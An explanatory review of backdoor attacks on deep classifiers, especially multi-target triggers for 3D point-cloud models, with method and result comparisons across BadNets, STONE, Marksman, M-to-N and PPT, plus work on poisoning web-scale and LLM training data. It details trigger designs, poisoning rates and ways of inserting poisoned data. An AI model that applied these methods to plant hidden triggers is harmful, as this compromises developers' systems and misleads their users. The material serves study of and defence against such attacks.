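# Multi-target backdoor attacks on deep models and 3D point-cloud classifiers

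## What are a backdoor and a point-cloud classifier?

A backdoor attack plants a hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model during training. The model classifies ordinary inputs correctly, but it assigns inputs that contain a particular pattern (the trigger) to a class the attacker chose in advance (the target class). In most published attacks on 3D data, the trigger has a single target class (a one-to-one attack). A multi-target, or one-to-N, attack uses a trigger with N settings, such as different positions, each with its own target class.

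Most research on backdoors concerns image classifiers. Fewer and more recent studies concern models that classify 3D point clouds, the sets of coordinates that laser scanners and depth cameras produce. In *PointBA*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2021) presented what they believed to be the first backdoor attacks on such models. In the preprint *STONE*, Shan, Lian and Wang (2025) described what they call the first one-to-N attack on these models in which the attacker can alter only the training data.

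### How poisoned data teaches a second rule

A classifier learns from a training set, in which each input comes with its correct label. Its developers collect this set and choose the architecture of a network, which has many adjustable numbers called parameters. For each input, the network outputs one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. A loss function measures how far the scores are from the correct label, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters step by step to make the total loss over the training set small. The developers then test the model on labelled inputs kept out of training and measure its accuracy, the share it classifies correctly.

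Nothing in this procedure checks that the labels are true. Suppose an attacker copies some of the training images, adds the same small mark to each copy and labels all the copies "dog". Guo, Tondi and Barni (2022), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write the loss on such a training set as two sums:

total loss = Σ L(f(x), y) over the clean samples + Σ L(f(x̃), t) over the poisoned samples

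Here L is the loss function, f(x) is the network's scores on a clean input x, and y is that input's true label. A poisoned input x̃ carries the trigger, and t is the target class. The training algorithm minimises the two sums together and cannot distinguish between them. The clean samples train the network on the normal task. The poisoned samples include horses and cats as well as dogs, all labelled "dog", so only the mark predicts the label. The network can therefore lower both sums by learning to recognise animals and also to output "dog" whenever the mark is present. The model passes a test on unmarked images because they test only the first of these rules.

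The earliest demonstrations in deep networks date from 2017. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used MNIST, a standard set of greyscale images of handwritten digits, and a small network that classifies 99.5% of them correctly. They tried two triggers, a single bright pixel and a small pattern of bright pixels, both placed in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. They picked training images at random, added copies with the trigger and a false label to the training set, and retrained the network.

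They tested the single-pixel trigger on all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. The network failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered digits. Its error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and in some runs fell slightly. In another version of the attack, the trigger was meant to make the network label every digit as the next one up, and this failed on only 0.56% of triggered images. That single trigger can produce all ten labels, but the attacker cannot choose among them because the label depends on the digit in the image.

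Gu and colleagues also looked for the second rule inside the network. A convolutional network slides small pattern detectors, called filters, across the image, and some filters in the first layer specifically detected the trigger. In a larger network for US traffic signs, they found no such filters, but groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was present.

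The traffic-sign experiment used three triggers the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. The three backdoored networks misclassified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of the triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. The team then stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Average accuracy on clean images was 90.0% before the attack and between 87.1% and 90.2% after it, but with the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%.

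*BadNets* shows that one set of parameters can hold both rules. It is weaker evidence about what poisoned data can do alone, because its attacker also trains the model. Some MNIST runs converged only after changes to the step size and batch size, which someone who only contributes data could not make. The smallest share of triggered images that the paper highlights as sufficient is 10% of the training set, which is large by the standards of later work.

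*BadNets* uses dirty-label poisoning, in which samples that carry the trigger get the false target label. In clean-label poisoning, those samples keep their true label, so checking the labels reveals nothing wrong. Clean-label poisoning is harder for the attacker because the network can predict the correct label from the object alone, so training pushes it less strongly towards the trigger. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that is poisoned, which papers state either in total or per target class. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that the model classifies as the intended target, though papers differ over which test inputs to count. Clean accuracy (ACC) is accuracy on test inputs without a trigger.

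### Point clouds and pixel grids

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, and neighbouring pixels in the grid are also neighbours in the picture. Convolutional networks depend on this regularity because they apply the same filter at every position.

A point cloud is a set of points, each with x, y and z coordinates and sometimes extra values such as colour. The points are not arranged on a grid. The cloud of a chair has points on the seat and legs but none in the empty space around them, and in real scans the points are closer together in some places than in others. A computer has to store the points in some order, but changing that order does not change the object they describe. A classifier should therefore give the same answer for all n! (n × (n − 1) × … × 1) possible orders of a cloud of n points.

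*PointNet* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2016) compared ways of handling point order on a benchmark of 40 object types. An ordinary network that received the coordinates in arbitrary order classified 24.2% of the objects correctly. Sorting the points first raised this to 45.0%, and a network built for sequences reached 78.5%. The paper's new method, which ignores order by design, reached 87.1% in its basic form. Earlier researchers had avoided the problem by converting the cloud into a 3D grid of small cubes, which lost detail and used a great deal of memory.

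The *BadNets* trigger sets pixels at fixed positions to fixed brightness values. A point cloud has no pixel grid, so, as Li and colleagues point out, this trigger does not carry over directly. An attacker has to work with the coordinates of the points instead, by adding new points or by moving or rotating existing ones.

### PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN

Three networks recur throughout the literature on point-cloud backdoors. They differ mainly in how far they look at a point's surroundings.

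PointNet does not look at them at all. It passes each point separately through the same small network h, which turns the three coordinates into a long vector of features (1,024 of them in the version that Qi, Su and colleagues compared with its rivals). For each feature it then takes the maximum over all the points, a step known as max-pooling, and feeds the resulting vector to a final network γ, which produces the class scores:

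f(x₁, …, xₙ) = γ( maxᵢ h(xᵢ) )

The maximum of a set of numbers does not depend on their order, so the classifier's output does not depend on the order of the points. A feature can be pictured as a detector for a region of space. Its value is high for a point inside the region, so its maximum over the cloud shows whether any point lies there.

Each feature takes its final value from the point where it is largest, and many points supply no maximum for any feature. Qi and colleagues use the term "critical points" for those that supply at least one, and in their plots these points trace the object's skeleton. Removing the other points does not change the output, which helps explain why accuracy fell by only 2.4 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on the deletion method, when the team removed half of each cloud. This matters for backdoors because a new point changes the output only if it exceeds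 the current maximum in at least one feature. In our reading, a few points in a region the object does not reach can do this, however small their share of the cloud. The full PointNet also contains two small alignment networks, which estimate transformations of the points and their features and apply them before pooling. These networks raise its accuracy from 87.1% to 89.2%.

PointNet processes points one at a time, so it misses local structure, such as an edge or curve formed by neighbouring points. *PointNet++* (Qi, Yi and colleagues, 2017) addresses this by applying PointNet to small regions first. At each level, the network chooses a subset of the points as centres by farthest point sampling, which repeatedly adds the point farthest from all those already chosen and so spreads the centres over the whole object. A small PointNet then turns the points within a given radius of each centre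 into one feature vector, using their coordinates relative to the centre. The centres and their vectors form a smaller cloud, on which the next level repeats the procedure over larger regions.

A fixed radius works badly where points are sparse, so the full PointNet++ combines several radii and is trained on clouds with points randomly dropped. With both measures, its accuracy fell by less than one percentage point when the test clouds had 256 points instead of 1,024.

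*Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) presents DGCNN, a network that links each point to its 20 nearest neighbours in a graph. For each link from a point xᵢ to a neighbour xⱼ, the network computes a set of features from the position xᵢ and the offset xⱼ − xᵢ. It then takes the maximum of each feature over all of the point's links, and these maxima form the point's new feature vector.

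The graph is "dynamic" because every layer rebuilds it. From the second layer on, it connects points with similar feature vectors rather than points that are close in space, so points on two legs at opposite corners of a table can become neighbours. After four of these layers, DGCNN pools over the whole cloud, much as PointNet does. Rebuilding the graph improved accuracy only slightly, from 92.2% with a fixed graph to 92.9% with a dynamic one.

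In Wang and colleagues' comparison on clouds of 1,024 points, PointNet classifies 89.2% of the test objects correctly, PointNet++ 90.7% and DGCNN 92.9%. All three retain information about where in the cloud a point lies, which probably matters more than these differences in accuracy for an attack that encodes the target class in the trigger's position (our reading). PointNet uses the coordinates directly. PointNet++ uses relative coordinates inside a neighbourhood but passes the coordinates of each centre to the next level. DGCNN includes xᵢ in every link, and Wang and colleagues show that without that term the operation would give the same output for a patch wherever it was.

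### The benchmark datasets

*3D ShapeNets* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2014) introduced ModelNet, a large collection of computer-aided design (CAD) models. Princeton University distributes two cleaned subsets of it, each already divided into training and test data. ModelNet40 has 12,311 models of 40 kinds of mostly man-made object, with 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. At a poisoning rate of 1%, an attacker poisons about 98 training clouds, or 24 or 25 per class if they are split evenly among four target classes. ModelNet10 covers ten of the classes, and its makers aligned the models' orientation by hand. Shan and colleagues count 4,899 models in it, with 3,991 for training and 908 for testing.

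A CAD model describes surfaces, so researchers have to convert it to a point cloud. The usual method, from the PointNet paper, spreads 1,024 points evenly over the surface and scales the result to fit inside a sphere of radius 1. These clouds lack the gaps, stray points and uneven density of a real scan, so a high success rate on ModelNet is only indirect evidence that an attack would work on a real system such as a car's laser scanner.

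ShapeNetPart was originally built for dividing objects into their parts. In *A Scalable Active Framework for Region Annotation in 3D Shape Collections*, Yi, Kim and colleagues (2016) labelled 31,963 models in 16 categories point by point, but they kept only expert-verified labels for the benchmark release. The version used in point-cloud papers has 16,881 objects, and backdoor studies use its 16 categories as classes. The classes vary greatly in size, with 5,271 tables, 3,758 chairs and 2,690 aeroplanes, but only 66 rockets and 55 caps. A program that always answered "table" would be right for about 31% of the collection (our arithmetic), and a model that misclassified every cap would lose only about a third of a percentage point of overall accuracy.

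## What can the attacker do, and in what sense does one trigger map to several labels?

A trained classifier is deterministic, so if an attacker adds a trigger to a scan of a chair and the model labels the result "table", it will label that exact point cloud "table" every time. But a one-to-N attack seems to need the same trigger to produce "table" on one occasion and "lamp" on another.

One trigger can map to several labels if "trigger" means a procedure for modifying a point cloud instead of a fixed set of points. Shan and colleagues write this procedure as a function T(x, t), which takes a clean cloud x and a target class t and returns a modified cloud. For the same chair x, T(x, table) and T(x, lamp) are different clouds, so the classifier can give them different labels. In STONE, the procedure inserts a small sphere of points, and the target class determines the sphere's position, which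 is the trigger setting.

This definition does not require the settings to resemble one another, so T could be a look-up table of N unrelated patterns. Shan and colleagues call a combination of distinct trigger types "N-to-N" and argue that it scales badly, because there are only so many types and each has its own training requirements. In our reading, the classifier has to link N patterns to N labels whether the attacker combines distinct types or adjusts a single trigger, and the difference lies in how the attacker generates the patterns. Changing a trigger's position is an easy way to create new settings, but nearby positions are hard for the model to distinguish.

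### The training objective

The loss in the previous section needs only one change: the poisoned samples now have N targets instead of one, so their sum splits into one part per target. Training minimises

Σ L(f(x), y) over the clean samples + Σₙ₌₁ᴺ Σ L(f(T(x, n)), n) over the clouds x assigned to target n

The N targets have to share the poisoned samples.

Suppose the poisoned set contains chairs, cars and lamps under every setting. The presence of a sphere then only narrows the label to the N targets, so the network has to respond to the sphere's position to lower the loss further. If two settings produce nearly the same features inside the network, their terms in the sum pull the parameters in opposite directions, and some triggered inputs may receive the other setting's label (a cross-target error).

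In STONE, the attacker chooses T in advance and the victim minimises the training loss. In *Marksman Backdoor* (Doan, Lao and Li, 2022), the attacker does both, training the classifier and a trigger generator together so that each adapts to the other. The training objective also multiplies the poisoned term by a weight α, which sets the importance of the backdoor relative to normal accuracy. On our reading, an attacker who only supplies data cannot set such a weight and can adjust the balance only through the number of poisoned samples.

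### Types of payload

Doan and colleagues borrow a distinction from malware research between the trigger, which activates an attack, and the payload, the malicious behaviour that follows. Backdoor papers use several payloads with confusingly similar names. The table applies each payload to the same example, in which the classifier has C classes and the attacker can add a small sphere of points to a scan of a chair.

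| Payload | Rule | Label of the chair with a sphere |
|---|---|---|
| All-to-one | f(T(x)) = t | Always "table"; a car with the sphere also becomes "table" |
| All-to-all | f(T(x)) = y + 1, returning to the first class after the last | Always the class listed after "chair"; a car becomes the class listed after "car" |
| One-to-N | f(T(x, t)) = t for N chosen classes | "Table", "lamp" or another of the N targets, depending on the sphere's position |
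| M-to-N | f(T(x, t, m)) = t for N chosen classes and any m from 1 to M | Any of the N targets, with M interchangeable spheres for each |
| Every-class | f(T(x, t)) = t for all C classes | Any class the model knows |

"All" in all-to-one refers to the original classes of the inputs, while "one" in one-to-N refers to the trigger design. An all-to-all attack gives the attacker only one possible label for a given input, even though its name sounds the most powerful. For example, the all-to-all experiment in *BadNets* turned each digit into the next one up.

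Hou, Hua and colleagues (2022) introduced the M-to-N payload in *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm*. They pick M clean images from each of N target classes and embed them invisibly in other images, which gives M × N triggers. Any one of a target's M triggers can produce its label, so the backdoor still works if a defender destroys only some of them. They poison only images from outside the N target classes. We infer that the training data therefore contain no example of a trigger turning one target class into another, and that the model has to generalise to those cases.

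In *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) backdoored models trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, so that an attacker could make them predict any class. In *IU*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) pursued the same goal with triggers that are harder to see. Marksman also lets an attacker choose any class, but the attacker needs much more access.

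### Two meanings of "universal"

Shan and colleagues call an attack universal if its trigger works on inputs of any original class, and domain-restricted if it works only on certain inputs, such as scans of people. Xiang (2021), in *A Backdoor Attack Against 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, describes a restricted attack, in which all the poisoned samples come from one source class.

Schneider and colleagues call a backdoor "universal" if it works on any input and can reach every target class. Shan and colleagues require only the first property, so an all-to-one attack can be universal in their sense although it has a single target. STONE with four targets on ModelNet40 is also universal in that sense, but it reaches only four of the 40 labels. The title of the STONE paper is therefore not a claim about all classes. It is best to use "universal attack" for an attack that works on any input and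 "every-class backdoor" for one that can reach every target class.

### Choosing the target after training

An attacker may poison a dataset long before anyone uses a model trained on it. Schneider and colleagues argue that such an attacker is unlikely to know which of thousands of classes will matter, partly because developers reuse large models for many purposes. A backdoor that covers every class lets the attacker wait to choose a target class until they have an input to disguise.

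Hou and colleagues describe an attacker who needs several labels. A company controls its office doors with face recognition, and each manager has a private office. Someone who wants documents from several offices has to pass as a different manager at each door, which a single-target backdoor does not allow. In their road-sign example, the attacker can make a model classify a stop sign as "no entry", "speed limit", "keep right" or "straight ahead".

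In a one-to-N attack, the attacker can choose only among the N classes planted during training, so a manager hired later cannot be a target. The attacker also needs access to the training data and, later, to the input when the model is used. For a point cloud, access to the input means altering the file or getting extra points into the scan itself. An attacker who always wants the same label gains nothing from the extra trigger settings and has to divide the poisoned samples among them.

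### What the attacker sees and controls

The attacks also differ in what they require before the model is in use. The comparison includes attacks on images and IBAPC, a point-cloud attack that Fan, He and colleagues present in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Cloud Classifier in Graph Spectral Domain* (2024).

| Attack | Access to training data | Other models | Victim's model and training |
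|---|---|---|---|
| STONE, by Shan and colleagues | Alters a small share of samples and their labels | None needed | Neither seen nor controlled |
| Universal Backdoor Attacks, by Schneider and colleagues | Has the labelled dataset; alters chosen samples and labels | Public surrogate | Neither seen nor controlled |
| IU, by Lin and colleagues | Has the dataset; alters samples and labels | Public surrogate | Neither seen nor controlled |
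| M-to-N, by Hou and colleagues | Full access to the dataset | Trains its own networks to embed triggers | Neither seen nor controlled |
| Marksman, by Doan and colleagues | Full | Trains its own trigger generator | Full control, then delivery to the victim |
| IBAPC, by Fan and colleagues | Used in the attacker's own training | Trains its own trigger function | Updates the model and the trigger function in turn |

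STONE's claim to be first depends on the last column. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that IBAPC already has a multi-target extension but exclude it because its attacker does not work in a black-box setting.

The paper uses "black-box" in two ways. Its introduction describes an attacker who can access only the model's inputs and outputs, which fits someone sending queries to a finished model. Its formal assumptions describe an attacker who cannot access the architecture, parameters or training process, cannot control the hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as step size), and can poison only a small share of the data, typically less than 10%. The formal definition is the relevant one for data poisoning because the attacker acts before there is a model to query.

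Even this version covers quite different situations. Lin and colleagues associate data poisoning with black-box attacks and changing a model's parameters with white-box ones, yet their attacker has a surrogate, a public model that stands in for the victim's. In their main experiment, the surrogate is a ResNet-18 (a standard image network) trained on ImageNet-1K, and the victim trains the same architecture on the same dataset. Schneider and colleagues also pair a ResNet-18 surrogate with a ResNet-18 victim on that dataset. In these experiments, the attacker never sees the victim's parameters but has a model similar to the victim's finished one. Schneider and colleagues' experiments with 2,000 to 6,000 classes are a harder test, because the surrogate is CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and the victim is a larger ResNet.

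An attack that requires more access is not necessarily less realistic. The Marksman attacker trains a model and supplies it to the victim, and many developers start from models that others have trained. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) as ways to compromise AI coding agents. An attacker who contributes a few files to a public collection needs less access but has to get those files into the training set.

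### Can an attacker get poisoned data into a training set?

Most papers on poisoning assume that the attacker has already done this. Shan and colleagues assume a generous limit of 10% of the training data, which is about 984 clouds in ModelNet40 (our arithmetic). Their experiments on the poisoning rate use 0.3% to 4%, and 0.3% is only about 30 clouds.

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption for images and text. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. When a website's domain expires, anyone can buy it and serve different pictures from the same addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the people who compiled the list and those who train on it see different data. At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control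 of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 41,000 of its 408 million images (our arithmetic). For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M and 0.61% of FaceScrub, a much smaller and older set of faces.

Someone who buys a domain cannot edit the captions, whereas STONE's attacker can change labels freely. Carlini and colleagues get around this by choosing addresses whose captions already name the desired class and replacing the pictures. In a local simulation, they replaced 1,000 images, 0.00025% of LAION-400M, and made the trained model misclassify a chosen picture as the target in 60% of cases. That experiment targeted particular pictures and used no reusable trigger, so it is more direct evidence that an attacker can insert data than that a one-to-N backdoor is feasible.

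The team bought some of the expired domains and, without serving any poisoned images, counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two datasets for signs of such an attack and found none. Their main recommendation is that the datasets' compilers publish a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if the file does. Six of the ten datasets they studied adopted it.

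More recent work on language models suggests that the percentage of poisoned data can be a misleading measure of how difficult an attack is. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. The attack failed with 100 documents. If point-cloud classifiers behaved the same way, a larger training set would offer little protection, but Souly and colleagues tested only text models with a single target behaviour.

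There is less evidence of deliberate attempts outside the laboratory, and it concerns text. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes research on the Pravda network, a set of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts that tried to make AI models repeat its propaganda. Follow-up research found that popular chatbots cited associated sites. In our reading, this campaign involved no hidden trigger, and a chatbot can cite a page it found by live search without having trained on it. According to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, AI companies' filtering makes their models hard to poison, and specialised systems with narrower datasets and fewer checks are more attractive targets.

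### Where 3D training data comes from

The benchmarks in STONE's experiments are poor candidates for split-view poisoning. ModelNet40 is a fixed collection that users download as a whole, so an attacker would have to tamper with a copy of it. Xiang instead justifies the poisoning assumption by arguing that developers who need a lot of data may collect it from as many sources as possible, some of which could be attackers.

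Large 3D collections now fit that description. *Objaverse-XL* (Deitke, Liu and colleagues, 2023) contains 10.2 million objects gathered from the web, compared with about 51,000 in the commonly used part of ShapeNet, which relied on professional designers. About 5.5 million come from the code-sharing site GitHub and 3.5 million from Thingiverse, a site for 3D-printing designs. The model-sharing site Sketchfab supplied 800,000, users of the scanning app Polycam 71,000, and the Smithsonian Institution 2,400. The public can upload to all of these sources except the Smithsonian.

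Deitke and colleagues removed duplicate files, files that would not render and objects that an image classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsuitable. None of these steps is designed to detect a small cluster of extra points (our reading). Human inspection covers far fewer objects. In *Objaverse++*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) hand-annotated 10,000 of the more than 800,000 objects in an earlier collection. On GitHub, the file name is used as the object's description, so an uploader controls both the shape and the text that a developer might turn into a label. This would allow dirty-label poisoning without an expired domain (our reading), although Deitke and colleagues used the collection to train models that generate new views of objects, not classifiers.

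Objaverse-XL includes a hash for each object. In *File checksums*, a discussion thread about the dataset, a maintainer explains that the files are spread across other people's sites, whereas those of the first Objaverse are on the project's own servers and will not change. If the download software checks the hashes, users can detect a file that someone has replaced since the compilers indexed it. Hashes do not protect against an object that already contained a trigger when its creator uploaded it.

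## How do attacks on image models encode several target labels?

A one-to-N trigger must encode which target class t the attacker chose, and attacks on image models do this in several ways. The oldest method varies the strength of a single visible mark. Newer methods compute a different, nearly invisible pattern for each combination of image and target class. They can target many more classes, but the attacker usually needs the whole dataset and their own trained network, and in one case needs control of the victim's training.

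### One mark at several strengths

Xue, He and colleagues introduced the one-to-N attack on images in 2020. As Hou and colleagues describe it, the trigger is a small square in the bottom right corner of the image, and the attacker changes its pixels by a different amount for each target class. The attacker adds the trigger to some training images at each strength and labels them with the matching target class, so the network has to learn to tell the strengths apart.

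The trigger setting is easiest to identify when the corner looks the same in every image. In MNIST the corner is always dark, so the brightness of the square directly reveals the setting. In photographs the corner may show sky in one image and road in the next, so we think the same change produces different final values.

Hou and colleagues' tests with four target classes fit this explanation. The ASR was 99.61% on MNIST but 87.35% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. It was 76.34% on GTSRB, which contains 43 kinds of German traffic sign, and 88.20% on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The team rebuilt the attack without access to the original code, so these figures may differ from those the original implementation would produce.

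Yin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *FFCBA*, found that the attack was much weaker, even with 20% of the training set poisoned. Its ASR was 42% or 58% on CIFAR-10, depending on the network, and 6% to 12% on two datasets with 90 and 100 classes. Clean accuracy fell by 2.8 to 9.6 percentage points. These ASRs are averages over all labels, so the attack probably had to distinguish far more than four strengths (our reading). A colour channel has 256 brightness levels, so 100 strengths spread across them would be only two or three levels apart (our arithmetic).

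Doan and colleagues put the practical limit of the method at four targets. *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks* (2025) shows experimentally that a trigger can work at strengths other than the one used in training, which may be one reason for the limit. In our reading, this helps an attacker with a single target but makes cross-target errors more likely when each strength has its own label.

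Other attacks separate their triggers by colour channel or image region. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Ni and colleagues, 2022) calls the corner square "obvious" and instead hides separate triggers in the red, green and blue channels, each with its own target, which allows three targets. *SFIBA* (2025) assigns each class its own image region and trigger shape to try to cover every class by data poisoning alone. We think its use of position is the closest to STONE's among the image attacks.

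### A generator trained together with the victim

Marksman replaces the hand-made settings with a neural network g. This generator receives an image x and a target class t and produces a faint pattern, which the attacker adds to the image:

T(x, t) = x + g(x, t), where no pixel value changes by more than ε

Doan and colleagues set ε to 0.05, which is about 13 of the 255 brightness steps if pixel values run from 0 to 1 (our arithmetic). The pattern depends on both the image and the class, so the attacker's secret is the generator rather than a fixed set of pixels.

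The training objective has two levels. The classifier f minimises

Σ L(f(x), y) over the clean samples + α Σ L(f(T\*(x, t)), t) over the poisoned samples, with t ≠ y

subject to the constraint that T\* is the best trigger function for that classifier, meaning the one that minimises

Σ L(f(T(x, t)), t) − β‖g(x, t)‖₂ over the poisoned samples

The first term of the constraint rewards patterns that produce the chosen label. The second rewards a larger overall pattern, which spreads the changes over the whole image, while ε keeps each change small. Without the second term, the generator could alter only a few pixels.

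Solving the constraint exactly would require finding a new optimal generator after every update to the classifier. Doan and colleagues instead alternate between training the two networks. The classifier trains at every step against a copy of the generator that they refresh only occasionally, for example after each pass through the data, because a constantly changing generator would slow the classifier's training.

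The paper's account of α is inconsistent. In the objective above, α = 1 gives the clean and poisoned sums equal weight, but according to the appendix, α = 1 leaves the classifier without a backdoor and the best value is about 0.8. We think the experiments may have used a version in which α multiplies the clean sum and 1 − α multiplies the poisoned sum.

To measure the ASR, the team paired each test image with every label except its true one. The table gives the results for this attack with 10% of the data poisoned, and for a simpler one that uses a separate visible patch for each class. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

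| Dataset | Classes | Marksman: clean accuracy (change in points) | Marksman: ASR | Separate patches: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 98.3% (−0.6) | 100.0% | 29.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.3% (−0.5) | 100.0% | 48.7% |
| GTSRB | 43 | 97.9% (−1.0) | 99.7% | 37.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 57.5% (−0.4) | 99.9% | 0.3% |

The patches fail on Tiny ImageNet partly because 200 targets share the poisoned samples, which leaves each patch with 0.05% of the training set (our calculation). With 50% of the data poisoned, the patches reached 95.1% to 99.6% across the four datasets but lowered clean accuracy by 2.2 to 5.8 points.

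Doan and colleagues also tested the generator in a setting where the attacker does not control the victim's training. They froze the generator and used it to poison data for new classifiers, which they trained from scratch. The ASR on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB was at least 99.1%, even when the new classifier had a different architecture. They do not report the poisoning rate for this test.

Huang and Wong (2025), in *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers*, ran a similar test with 1% of the data poisoned. Marksman's ASR was only 10.8% on GTSRB and below 1% on three other datasets. The poisoning rate could explain much of this, but the two teams' results for the patch attack also differ. Huang and Wong report an ASR of 94.7% for patches on CIFAR-10 at 1% poisoning, nearly double what Doan and colleagues found at 10%. Such large differences between versions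 of a simple attack make it hard to trust either team's comparison with rival attacks.

### Hidden pictures from the target class

Hou and colleagues train three networks to hide the M-to-N attack's trigger pictures inside other images. An embedding network combines a clean image with a greyscale trigger picture into one poisoned image. A recovery network learns to extract the trigger picture from the poisoned image, and a discriminator learns to distinguish poisoned images from clean ones. The losses from these two networks train the embedding network to keep the trigger recoverable and the poisoned image natural-looking.

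The recovery network is essential. In a test on CIFAR-10 with four targets, the embedding network alone produced an ASR of 11.08%, and adding the recovery network raised it to 99.36%. We think that without the recovery loss, the embedding network can keep the image close to the original by leaving out most of the trigger. Greyscale triggers also worked better than colour ones on the ImageNet subset, reaching 94.2% compared with 52.7%. Hou and colleagues' explanation is that colour can mislead the recovery network.

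On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, the team tested two, four and five targets with one or ten triggers per target, and the ASR ranged from 93.6% to 100%. Clean accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the unpoisoned model's. It fell more on the ImageNet subset, from 99.0% to 97.0% with five targets and one trigger per target.

The results do not get steadily worse as targets are added, so the effect of N is hard to judge. In one series on CIFAR-10, four targets gave an ASR of 93.62% and five gave 99.72%. A fifth target should not make the task easier, so we think the gap probably reflects the choice of trigger pictures or chance variation in training. Hou and colleagues repeated one setting, ten triggers for each of four targets, with two random selections of pictures. The ASRs were 99.87% and 99.95%, and they conclude that the selection changes the ASR by less than 1%. However, their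 main results for the same setting are 98.23% and 95.55% on two different networks.

The claim that the attack needs only 2% of the training data is based on an experiment that varied the poisoning rate for a single target class. That experiment does not show how much data five targets would need.

Hou and colleagues measure visibility with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when the poisoned image differs less from the original. For four targets, their images average 44.88 dB, compared with 29.80 dB for the corner-square attack. By our arithmetic, this corresponds to a typical change of about 1.5 brightness levels per pixel for the hidden pictures and 8 for the square. PSNR is only a rough guide to what people notice. WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the image, scores 23.32 dB, although Hou and colleagues describe its results as indistinguishable from the originals.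 The square is plainly visible but scores higher than WaNet because PSNR averages the strong change in one corner over the whole image.

Spreading the trigger out also affects which image transformations it survives. Shrinking the test images and padding them back to size cut the square's ASR from 87.35% to 12.91%, while the ASR for the hidden pictures was still 91.59%. The square held up better under moderate JPEG compression, with an ASR of 68.33% compared with 47.65% for the hidden pictures. Hou and colleagues attribute this to compression tending to discard the fine detail that carries the hidden picture.

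### Noise that points towards the target

A picture from the target class contains features that the classifier would learn anyway from clean data. Huang and Wong make this idea explicit in their attack, Poisoning via Positive Triggers (PPT). They sort triggers by their effect on a classifier without a backdoor. A positive trigger moves the input towards the target label, a negative trigger moves it away, and a neutral trigger has no effect. Most backdoor triggers are neutral. For example, a checkerboard in the corner does not make a normal classifier mistake a dog for a cat, so the attacked model has to learn the link between the checkerboard and "cat" entirely from the poisoned samples.

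PPT's attacker first trains an ordinary classifier f on clean data as a surrogate. To make a trigger for image x and target t, the attacker calculates how each pixel should change to lower the surrogate's loss for t, takes a small step in that direction and repeats:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ − s · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₖ), t)) )

Here s is the step size, and Π limits the total change to any pixel to 0.05, as in Marksman. This procedure is called projected gradient descent. It is a standard way to make adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to cause an ordinary model to make mistakes. PPT also adds these altered images to the training set, which makes the victim model respond more strongly to the same kind of noise. Once the model is in use, the attacker can apply the procedure to any image with any target label.

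Huang and Wong tested dirty-label poisoning at 1% of the training set and clean-label poisoning at 10%. SVHN contains digits from photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | PPT ASR, dirty-label at 1% | Patch ASR, dirty-label at 1% | PPT ASR, clean-label at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (10 classes) | 93.13% | 99.32% | 86.83% |
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 98.53% | 94.71% | 92.22% |
| GTSRB (43) | 85.48% | 23.60% | 39.83% |
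| Tiny ImageNet (200) | 22.23% | 0.23% | 24.01% |

Clean accuracy stayed within one point of the unpoisoned model's in all eight PPT runs. With only ten classes, patches work about as well as PPT, and on SVHN they work better. PPT outperforms patches when there are more classes, although at 1% poisoning it still fails on more than three-quarters of attempts on Tiny ImageNet. Raising the poisoning rate to 10% increased its ASR on that dataset by 51 points, to roughly 75% (our arithmetic). Some ASRs in the paper's text differ from those in its results table by up to ten points, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

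The attacker's surrogate network does not need to match the victim's architecture exactly. Huang and Wong paired four surrogate networks with four victims, and with 1% dirty-label poisoning the attack success rate ranged from 87% to 99%.

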